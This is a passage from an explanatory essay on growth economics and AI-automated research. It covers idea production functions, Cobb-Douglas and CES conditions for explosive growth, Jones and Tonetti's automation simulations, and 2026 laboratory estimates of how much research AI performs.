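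The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that labor's share may fall but will not reach zero, because people who can cheaply satisfy their other needs will spend more on "relational" services such as teaching, therapy and hospitality. He cites research attributing over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. In an experiment with art prints, participants valued human-made work 44% more when it was the only copy, but AI-generated work only 21% more.

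The experiment suggests that people value human involvement, but it provides little evidence of how much of their income they would spend on it. Imas also notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Many of those jobs may exist because machines cannot yet do them, rather than because customers insist on a person.

Trammell objects that comparing rich and poor people today leaves out the new products that technology will create. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagines a Mongolian centuries ago who expects that people will one day have enough horses, yogurt and tents and will spend the rest of their income on singers. Machines made many new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. This is good evidence against assuming that greater wealth must shift spending toward services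 performed by people, though singers are a much narrower group than the teachers, nurses and carers Imas has in mind.

Both economists say the outcome could go either way. Imas proposes asking customers how much more they would pay for a service if a person still did one part of it, for example if a doctor delivered the diagnosis after machines had done everything else. Economists do not yet have such data for the whole economy.

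## Automating research under Cobb-Douglas and CES

Other models of automated research include a feedback loop that Restrepo's extension lacks. In these models, better technology raises output, part of the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. Whether growth then explodes depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find and on how much the research tasks left to people slow the rest of the research.

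### How fast ideas get harder to find

The standard idea production function, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995, is

growth rate of technology = R^λ / A^β,

up to a constant factor, where R is research effort, A is the level of technology and β, as in Restrepo's extension, measures how much harder ideas become to find. λ is below one if people who do research at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. In the long run only the ratio of the two exponents matters, so economists can set λ to one and rescale β to match.

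In these units, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that β is about 3 for the whole economy. Doubling the level of technology then cuts the progress from a given research effort to an eighth. For technology to improve by 1% a year, research effort has to grow by 3% a year. This fits the past century, when the number of researchers grew greatly while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

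However, β varies widely between fields. Trammell and Korinek note that the research workforce in semiconductors has grown a fifth as fast as the efficiency of chips, which implies a β of 0.2 if the industry did not benefit from ideas developed elsewhere. In AI software, the computing power needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year, which means efficiency has roughly doubled. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than efficiency, so β is slightly below one.

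The estimate of β for the whole economy may also be too high for AI. As research employed a larger share of the population, researchers' average ability fell, and correcting for this lowers the estimate from 3 to about 1.7. A laboratory that runs many copies of its most capable AI system would avoid that decline.

### Partial automation under Cobb-Douglas

If AI automates research while production still depends on people, output and the capital stock grow in proportion to A times the number of workers. Because machines do the research, research effort also grows in proportion to A, so growth accelerates only if β is below one. With β at 3, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With a constant population, growth still fades. Automating research would have little direct effect on labor's share of income, because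 research is only about 3% of the economy and production would still depend on people.

The transition could still be rapid. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the AI chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This assumes that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second. With the higher estimates that Restrepo cites, the chips could run between 10,000 and 1 million. But the stock of chips has doubled about every ten months, and growth at that rate would soon make up for even a large overestimate. With β at 3, doubling research effort once would eventually raise the level of technology by 26%.

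Growth can explode at a higher β if machines also do part of the work in production. With a fixed number of people, the two formulas are

Y = A·K^α (up to a constant factor), and growth rate of A = K^ξ / A^β,

where ξ is capital's exponent in research. Since people save a constant fraction of output, capital eventually grows in proportion to it. Replacing Y with K in the first formula gives K = A·K^α, or

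K = A^(1/(1−α)).

Putting this into the second formula gives

growth rate of A = A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

If the exponent is positive, the growth rate rises with the level of technology. The condition for hyperbolic growth, which Aghion and colleagues derived, is therefore

ξ/(1−α) > β.

If tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, α is the automated share of tasks in production and ξ is the automated share in research. The next table shows the share of research that machines would have to do.

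| Automated share of production, α | Required share of research, β = 1 | Required share of research, β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 67% | Impossible (207%) |
| 2/3 | 33% | Impossible (103%) |
| 0.9 | 10% | 31% |

In the earlier Cobb-Douglas models, which took technological progress as given, growth had a finite limit as long as people still did any tasks. With the feedback through research, growth can explode even while people do 10% of production and most research, because under Cobb-Douglas those tasks don't cap output.

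### Feedback between software, hardware and the rest of the economy

A single β cannot represent fields in which ideas get harder to find at very different rates. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models a network of research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the technological feedback between sectors and the economic feedback from higher output to more research together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The paper uses β values of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research.

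A simplified version of the condition reproduces their thresholds. The amount of research AI can do depends on effective computing power, which is the number of chips times hardware quality times software efficiency. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in some field. If effective computing power rises by 1%, research effort in that field rises by f per cent, and its technology eventually improves by f/β per cent. Better software and hardware then raise effective computing power again. Growth explodes if this second increase is larger than the initial 1%.

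| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Further increase in effective computing power | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | 100% |
| Hardware research only | f/0.2 = 5f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| All research, and production | about 7.5f | 13% |

The last row adds the economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more chips. General research contributes f/3.1, or 0.32f. If capital's exponent in production is one-third, saving and investment raise that to 0.48f. AI's work in production contributes another f.

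Fully automating software research alone reaches but does not exceed the threshold for a singularity, so a little automation elsewhere matters a lot. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Under the simplified condition, this combination turns an initial 1% increase into a further 1.32%, of which 0.25 percentage points come from hardware.

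The low thresholds depend mostly on the value of β for hardware, 0.2. If chip designers owed much of their progress to ideas from other industries, β would be higher. If it were 0.5, the threshold would rise from 20% to 50% for hardware alone, from 17% to 33% for software and hardware, and from 13% to 22% for all sectors.

They also depend on Cobb-Douglas, the only form in which a 1% rise in effective computing power raises research effort by f% however abundant computing power becomes.

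### Complementary research tasks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, combines research tasks by CES, with an elasticity below one. This is Benjamin Jones, who also developed the framework with Liu on better machines and more automation. He asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress if its machines improved. For a small improvement, the percentage gain equals machines' share of research spending times the percentage by which they improve, as in Hulten's theorem. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

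(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)).

Machines, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending. At σ = 0.5, infinitely productive machines would therefore speed up research 2.25-fold. The factor is the same as in goods production when freed inputs move to the remaining tasks, because the laboratory spends the money it saves on more human research. The calculation assumes that the laboratory can hire more researchers without driving up their pay.

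AI can do only some of the work of today's research equipment. Jones therefore also considers the case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the machine tasks, while the equipment for the other half, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, stays the same. The next table gives his results for σ = 0.5. The last column shows how much higher the level of technology would eventually be if β is 3.1 and faster progress does not pay for further research.

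| Change | Initial rise in the rate of progress | Eventual rise in technology |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the machine tasks | 1.44-fold | 12% |
| Machines become infinitely productive at all their present tasks | 2.25-fold | 30% |
| Machines also take over 25% of human tasks | 4-fold | 56% |
| Machines also take over 90% of human tasks | 225-fold | 5.7-fold |

Extreme intelligence is thus worth much more if AI can apply it to most research tasks. To speed up progress tenfold, AI would have to do slightly more than half of the work human researchers now do, however capable it was. Automating every task would not be enough either if machines did not improve. In Jones's example, machines do half of all research tasks but account for a third of spending. Using machines of the same quality for every task would speed up research only 2.25-fold, because they are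 just four times as cost-effective as people.

The choice of σ = 0.5 is based on a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated how the members of a team combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found complementarity in every field, with a median σ of about 0.5. The study compared teams of people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that his computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly that much. This is good evidence that the elasticity between calculation and the rest of economics is below one, but it doesn't give an exact value.

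Jones expects the results to differ by field. Thinking makes up nearly all the work in pure mathematics and software design, so highly capable AI could multiply progress there enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend more on experiments, so he expects AI to speed them up less. Economy-wide growth would face what he calls a "double bottleneck", because slow fields also hold back the production of goods.

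### How bottlenecks weaken the feedback

In Jones's model, faster progress does not increase the resources for research. In models where it does, complementarity changes the condition for an explosion by changing the automated tasks' share of research costs, which measures how strongly research responds to computing power. Under Cobb-Douglas, this share equals f, the share of tasks that are automated. When σ is below one and the automated tasks stay the same, it shrinks as computing power becomes abundant, as the income share of automated goods does in the earlier models.

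Suppose automated tasks initially account for half the costs in both software and hardware research, three times the threshold of 17%. The table shows how that share changes.

| Effective computing power rises by a factor of | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 0.002% |

Under Cobb-Douglas, growth accelerates without end. Under CES with σ = 0.5, the acceleration stops once effective computing power has grown fivefold, and with σ = 0.3, it stops once computing power has doubled.

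Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". In their example, training an AI system requires two processes, each accounting for half the total computing cost. If AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double.

### How fast automation has to advance

Automating more tasks raises the automated tasks' share of costs again. That share stays constant if the ratio of automated to remaining tasks rises by (1−σ)% for each 1% increase in effective computing power relative to the number of researchers. If effective computing power doubles every year and machines already do nearly all tasks, the fraction of tasks left to people has to shrink by 29% a year at σ = 0.5, and by 38% a year at σ = 0.3, to keep the share constant.

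Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. For growth to explode, automation has to speed up as growth does. If machines instead take over a constant 10% of the remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.5, the most research that people and unlimited computing power can do together grows by about 23% a year, which limits how far technology can accelerate.

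That could happen if progress in AI itself determined how fast automation advances. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this case for AI research with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Better AI technology has two effects. It raises efficiency, the amount of research that a given computer can do on automated tasks, and it expands capability, the automated share of tasks. An explosion requires both of the following to be above one:

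efficiency return = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research effort)

capability return = (rate at which remaining tasks shrink) / [(1−σ) × (growth of research effort)].

If AI's efficiency improves fast enough but its capability does not, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, AI takes on more and more tasks with the same amount of computing power, so each task receives less of it. Total research can then never exceed what the researchers and computers could do if all tasks were interchangeable. Of the two returns, only the return to capability depends on σ.

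Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent trends. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year and research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's data on the longest tasks that AI completes in half of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If task lengths in research have a Pareto tail like that of METR's test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. Because the model fixes the number of chips, Tadepalli counts only the 46% of the trend that he attributes to better software, and obtains a capability return of 3.45 at σ = 0.61.

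With these central values, even perfect complementarity between tasks (σ = 0) would not prevent an explosion, because the capability return would be 1.35. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs, both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he does not interpret this as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45% of the variation in the result, and uncertainty about σ for only 2%. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year in logarithmic terms, and at the lower figure the efficiency return would be about 0.1.

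The high capability return is uncertain because it comes from 96 test tasks with measured completion times, not from a record of what AI researchers do. It also counts a task as automated when AI completes it half the time. If real research contains more very long tasks than the tests do, each doubling automates less of the remaining work. The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments, counting only what is needed to run the AI systems doing research.

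### Researchers and experiments

AI research needs both ideas and experiments to test them. Millions of automated researchers might achieve little if the number of chips available for experiments stayed the same. Or they might make do with fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a CES function with two inputs: cognitive labor, whether human or AI, and computing power for research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of chips stays the same. If λ is one, the conditions for explosive growth in software are as follows.

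| Elasticity between cognitive labor and research computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below one | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |
| Exactly one (Cobb-Douglas) | β is smaller than the exponent on cognitive labor |
| Above one | β is below one |

The first condition is implausible because, if it held, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. β for software is about one, so the second condition fails and the third is on the boundary. Under Cobb-Douglas, software research therefore could not cause an explosion without more or better chips, even if AI did all the thinking.

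Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two inputs are substitutes, laboratories should have increased computing power per employee by a larger percentage than its relative price fell. They did, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

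But AI systems also became much larger, so testing an idea at full scale took more computing power. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore count the experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest systems. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, although computing power became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. Theory rules out a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments have to grow in fixed proportions.

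Under the first estimate, software could improve itself explosively if β is below one. Under the second, additional AI researchers would soon stop helping, and faster progress would require more chips, so it would depend on the slower feedback through hardware and investment. Which estimate is more accurate depends partly on how research works. If AI learned to predict the behavior of large systems from ever smaller experiments, a fixed stock of chips could support a growing number of useful experiments, and the first estimate would be closer to the truth.

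The data cannot settle the choice between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. As a result, the number of full-scale experiments, the central quantity in the second version, never changes in their data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of research and development computing power and final training runs used 10%. If the true ratio stayed constant, an error in its value would not affect the results, but a change in the ratio over the decade could affect the results of both versions. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

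### Limits to parallel research

All these formulas let a large enough research effort produce any rate of progress. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need ways to avoid duplicating work and to learn from each other's results.

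An exponent λ below one gives diminishing returns to adding researchers at any one time, but it still lets progress grow without limit as researchers multiply. Trammell proposes a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. Better tools, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

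A β below one is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a software explosion in this model. Nobody has good estimates of how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

AI might raise the ceiling substantially. Trammell and Korinek note that human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas more computing power can also go into larger, better integrated systems. But research may need information that only real economic activity produces. The economy would then have to grow before research could make full use of additional AI researchers.

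Incentives could also limit progress. In some growth models, an inventor profits only until someone develops a better product. If inventions came ever faster, each would earn profits for an ever shorter time, so firms would invest less in research than a growth explosion requires, even if one were technically possible.

### What AI laboratories measured in 2026

AI companies have begun to report how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI described its use of AI in research the same month, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research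 tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Both numbers exceed the Cobb-Douglas model's thresholds of 13 to 20%, but they do not show that AI research has crossed them. Even if 26% of software research were automated, feedback from software alone would return only 0.26% for each 1% gain. Hardware research would also have to be about 15% automated to reach the threshold, and Anthropic's figure does not cover chip design or manufacturing.

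The 26% figure also measures something different from the automated share in the Cobb-Douglas model. As Tadepalli explains, Anthropic divided its AI research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one. The exponent in a Cobb-Douglas function is a share of all research costs, including computing power. Work that machines took over long ago belongs in that function's automated share, but it counts for little in Anthropic's measure because it takes up little staff time. People may also still need to check work that Claude leads, so some of that work may be only partly automated.

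OpenAI's 46% is a success rate, so it is even further from being a share of tasks. It covers only tasks of a certain length that people chose to give to agents, and it ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If research tasks are complements, the work that agents fail at, or that nobody gives them, could limit progress more than you would expect from these averages.

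Under CES, the speed of automation matters more than its level, and the evidence on speed is ambiguous. If Anthropic's measure were the share of tasks automated, the share not yet automated would have fallen from more than 99% to 74% in six months, a decline of 44% a year. With Tadepalli's other central values, that gives a capability return of about 0.8, compared with 3.45 from METR's task lengths. The 0.8 estimate relies on only two dates and an imperfect measure, but the gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the 3.45 is.

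Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much improvements in AI raise the productivity of AI research, instead of using the automated share. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their calculation, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers imply around 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback would therefore be too weak at present to sustain acceleration, though they find it has been getting stronger. They call the calculation rough, and its reliance on engineers' speedups could overstate the effect on research if experiments or other tasks are the bottleneck.

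AI research could accelerate without the rest of the economy doing the same. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI might learn to optimize its own software very quickly, because computers can check the results, but improve slowly at work such as nursing or construction, for lack of data. Technology could then grow explosively in one sector while output, wages and the labor share changed much more gradually.

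## Simulations calibrated to past automation, 2026

Models of automated research show what would happen at a given pace of automation, but not how quickly machines will take over the rest of the economy's tasks. Charles Jones, who proposed the standard idea production function, and Tonetti estimate that pace for the United States since 1950 and use it to simulate the future. Their model includes complementary tasks, which hold growth back, and research that benefits from automation, which speeds it up. They call the March 2026 version preliminary, and several of its numbers differ from those they gave in January.

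### Where productivity growth comes from

In the model, productivity can rise because machines get better at their tasks, people get better at theirs, or other things improve, such as product quality or waste. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it for the same cost as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. Savings grow afterward because machines improve faster than people. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster, the automated task costs about 30% less after ten years than it would with people.

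The share of past growth that came from automation therefore depends on what counts as automation. It is zero if only the moment of switching counts. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. Companies such as Apple and Google contributed almost nothing in their first year, so their contribution is large only if later years are included.

They divide growth in total factor productivity as follows:

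productivity growth = (improvement of people + other improvements) + capital's share of income × (machines' lead),

where machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For US private business between 1950 and 2023, the rounded figures are

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%.

The −0.1% is the combined contribution of people and other sources to labor-augmenting technology, which improved by 2.3% a year. Automation also contributes to that improvement because it concentrates people on fewer tasks. If firms automate a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, automation contributes x/(1−σ). With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, that is 2.4%, about 0.1 percentage points more than the whole improvement.

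People barely improved in 73 years, but this excludes the effect of more education, which official statistics already subtract. Jones and Tonetti guess that a college graduate without a computer is not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays today than in 1950.

### Which tasks machines took over, and how fast

The calculation depends on which tasks firms automate first. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labor, on average, as the tasks people keep. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard and slow is often easy for machines. When tasks are complements, slow work uses more labor because the economy can't easily do less of it.

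If newly automated tasks used more labor than the average remaining task, automation would explain even more of the improvement in labor-augmenting technology. The −0.1% is therefore an upper bound, and the 3.6% lead is a lower bound. Both bounds fail if newly automated tasks used less labor than average. If they used half as much, the calculation would change as if x were halved.

No official statistic measures the share of tasks that have been automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do. It then estimated, at roughly ten-year intervals, how far firms had automated each one. The averaged estimates put the automated share of tasks in private business at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated just under 2% of the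 remaining tasks each year, a fairly stable pace that has slowed slightly since 2000. In the software industry, the pace has risen substantially.

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a set of slides from January, calls the ChatGPT estimate a "heroic measurement". The paper's January version warned that the estimate was its "weak link" and that better data could change the results. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its uncertainty, but repetition would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

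The task lists also exclude work that did not exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so a tractor is a new way to till soil. If inventors instead created many new tasks for people, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the share of work left to people shrank more slowly than the lists imply.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the economy's work. But capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42% in 2023, much as it falls in earlier models when automation of complementary tasks stops. Improvements in machines raise productivity only in proportion to that share, so their benefit would have faded too,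 and at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared.

The next table shows how this result depends on σ and on the ChatGPT estimate. The last row converts the percentages into levels. Actual productivity rose about 2.4-fold.

| US private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, x halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of people and other sources, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
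| Machines' lead, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Productivity growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Close to zero |
| Productivity in 2023 relative to 1950 with automation frozen, at most | 1.46 | 1.12 | 0.74 | About 2.4 |

A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. At σ = 0.5, the accounting implies that people's abilities and other sources of productivity together declined by 0.9% a year, and that automation more than made up for the decline. Jones and Tonetti note that resources might have been going to less productive uses, but such a large decline for 73 years is hard to believe, which suggests that σ is below 0.5 or that x is below 1.7%. At σ = 0.75, the loss in the January slides reaches 284%.

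The result in the last column weakens the finding more. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is twice the true pace, machines' lead almost disappears and freezing automation need not have caused any loss. The 87% therefore depends on that estimate at least as much as on σ.

The losses are smaller for individual industries. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least 57% of productivity growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail trade and in software, and 20% in computers. The later starting date explains much of the difference, since losses accumulate over time. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

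Cobb-Douglas does not fit these data. If all tasks are equally important, it implies that capital's share of income rose from 33% to 81%, as the automated share of tasks did, but capital's actual share rose only from 35% to 42%.

### Two simulations and three endings

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. With Q as the stock of ideas,

growth rate of Q = (research spending) / Q³,

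up to a constant factor. The exponent of 3 is the standard estimate for the whole economy. Research takes a constant fraction of output, and the same mix of people and machines that produces goods produces ideas. Automation therefore makes research cheaper, more research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Ideas improve people too, but only by 0.5% a year at first, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

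In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of US private business, where machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, every industry becomes like the computer industry, where machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people and firms automate about 4% of the tasks not yet automated each year.

History does not show what will happen to the last few tasks, so each simulation has three versions. In one, people always do 3% of tasks. In another, machines eventually do every task. In the third, which Jones and Tonetti use as their baseline, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

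| | People always do 3% of tasks | People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Machines eventually do every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's long-run share of income | 0% | About 36% | 100% |
| Long-run growth per person if past patterns continue | 0.5% | 19% | Explosive |
| Long-run growth per person if all industries become like computers | 0.5% | Explosive, with infinite income by about 2060 | Explosive, with infinite income by about 2060 |

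The explosions in the table are hyperbolic, and the 0.5% is the rate at which people improve.

In the simulation that continues past patterns, these endings make hardly any difference for the next 75 years, because the three versions differ only in the hardest tasks. In all three, growth per person rises from 2.0% to about 2.5% by 2075, and income is 3% above its old trend in 2040 and 13% above it in 2060. If firms kept automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, the share of tasks left to people would take until about 2130 to fall from 19% to 3%. It falls to 3% sooner in the simulation because automation speeds up. Present data cannot show which ending is coming.

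Part of the small acceleration may not come from automation. If people improved by 0.5% a year, other sources of productivity must have declined by 0.6% a year, and the simulation assumes that this decline slowly fades. Ending it completely would add about 0.6 percentage points to growth, slightly more than the whole increase by 2075.

Jones and Tonetti give one set of early growth rates for all three versions of the computer-industry simulation: 4.2% at the start, more than 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040. Income in 2040 is 2.4 times its old trend. It becomes infinite before 2060 unless people keep doing some essential tasks. But the simulation starts in 2020, and the US economy has grown much more slowly since then. A later break with the past would delay the explosion.

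Jones and Tonetti have changed the numbers as they revised the paper.

| If past patterns continue | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks, σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machines' lead in private business | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Productivity growth lost by freezing automation | 134% | 87% |
| Income above trend in 2040 and 2060 | 4% and 19% | 3% and 13% |
| Long-run result in the baseline version | Explosion | 19% growth |

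Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show slightly faster growth than the March version. If past patterns continue, income is 4% above trend in 2040 and 15% above in 2060. If all industries become like computers, growth reaches 13% in 2040 instead of 9.6%.

By summer, the value of σ seems to have changed again. Conversable Economist cites the published essay's estimate that if cognitive work accounts for half of all inputs, making it unlimited would raise output by 19%. Under the formula for infinitely productive tasks, that gain implies a σ of 0.2. The gain in the March paper was similar, but was based on a share of one-third and a σ of 0.3.

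### Why income shares can stay constant

In the baseline version, machines take over nearly all tasks, but labor still receives almost two-thirds of income. Neither an ordinary CES function with an elasticity of 0.3 nor a Cobb-Douglas combination of tasks would produce this result.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, as in Jones and Liu's framework, newly automated tasks offset the fall in capital's share caused by better machines. Suppose people do 20 of 100 tasks, and machine owners receive $56 for every $100 of wages, so capital's share is 36%. Machines then take over 10 more tasks. Owners now receive only $16 per $100 of wages from the 80 older machine tasks, because machine work has become much cheaper relative to human work. They receive another $40 from the 10 newly automated tasks, where machines have only recently become competitive. The total is again $56, so capital's share stays at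 36%. It also stays there when people's tasks fall from 10 to 5, and at every later halving.

The balance depends on how steeply machines' ability declines towards the hardest tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that near the end of the range, a machine's productivity relative to a person's is proportional to

(share of tasks that are harder still)^μ.

Capital's long-run share of income is then

1 / [μ·(1−σ)],

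provided that μ·(1−σ) is above one. A higher μ means that machines were much better at the old tasks than at the newest ones, so the old tasks have become very cheap and capital earns less.

The economy as a whole then looks like Cobb-Douglas. When firms have more machines per worker, they automate more tasks, and capital's share hardly changes. The elasticity between capital and labor, ε, therefore approaches one once automation has adjusted, even though σ is 0.3. This would explain how the labor share can stay stable despite strong bottlenecks. But it fits less well with the estimates of ε that Jones and Tonetti use to justify a low σ, most of which are well below one. The mismatch may arise because those estimates cover periods too short for automation to adjust fully.

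The resemblance to Cobb-Douglas lasts only while automation continues. If it stopped, capital's share would start falling, as it does in the exercise that freezes automation in 1950. The constant share also depends on an assumed shape for machines' abilities at tasks nobody has yet automated. Jones and Tonetti fit that shape to data on income shares and automation since 1950, which contain little information about the hardest tasks.

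### How close the economy is to the threshold for an explosion

Jones and Tonetti measure the feedback in the baseline version by a number, Φ. If total output rises by 1%, research spending rises by 1% and the stock of ideas eventually rises by a third of a per cent. The resulting improvements, together with the capital they pay for, raise output per person by Φ per cent. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. If it is below one, long-run growth per person is

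(Φ × population growth) / (1−Φ).

They calculate Φ at 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry. With the population growing by 1% a year, the first figure gives the 19% in the table. Growth would take well over a century to reach that rate, because it changes very slowly when Φ is close to one.

They also give an approximation that uses observable quantities:

Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1−σ)] / 3%.

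The numerator is the growth in output per person that people's own improvement and the current pace of automation could sustain if income shares stayed constant. The denominator is the initial growth rate of total output, and hence of research spending. Jones and Tonetti apply this formula only at σ = 0.3. The other two rows come from the same formula with only σ changed.

| σ | Φ with x = 1.7% (private business) | Long-run growth per person | Φ with x = 4% (computer industry) |
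|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 40% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | Explosive | 2.8 |

At the computer industry's pace, growth explodes at every value of σ, including zero. The economy is just below the threshold for an explosion at the pace of private business, and raising σ from 0.3 to 0.33, or x from 1.7% to 1.8%, would push it over. Long-run growth is 19% with the exact Φ of 0.95 but about 40% with the approximate value of 0.98. No available measurement of σ or x is precise enough to tell these cases apart.

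However, Jones and Tonetti's estimate of how fast machines improve also depends on σ, so changing σ alone is not quite consistent. A lower σ implies a smaller lead for machines in the past, which weakens the feedback further. If capital's long-run share stays at 36% and machines' lead is 2.2 points, the value from the accounting at σ = 0.1, then Φ is about 0.67 and long-run growth is about 2%. At σ = 0.5, the fully recalibrated Φ in the January slides is 1.40. Recalibration therefore widens the range of outcomes, from no lasting acceleration at σ = 0.1 to an explosion at σ = 0.5.

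In their slides, Jones and Tonetti use the formula 1/[(Φ−1) × initial growth rate] to estimate that even in that explosion, income would take about 178 years to become infinite. The same formula gives 23 years for the computer-industry simulation, although the simulated explosion takes about 40. They call the formula a rough approximation and attribute the delay to tasks that machines have not yet taken over.

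The March version also contains a numerical inconsistency that affects this result. It lists μ as 3.46, which with σ at 0.3 gives capital a long-run share of 41%, but Jones and Tonetti report 36%. A share of 36% requires a μ of about 4, or a σ of 0.2. With a share of 41%, Φ for private business would be about 1.13, so growth would eventually explode instead of settling at 19%. The 19% is therefore not a reliable prediction, although the simulated paths for the next few decades would probably look similar.

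### Whether the calibration or the form makes growth slow

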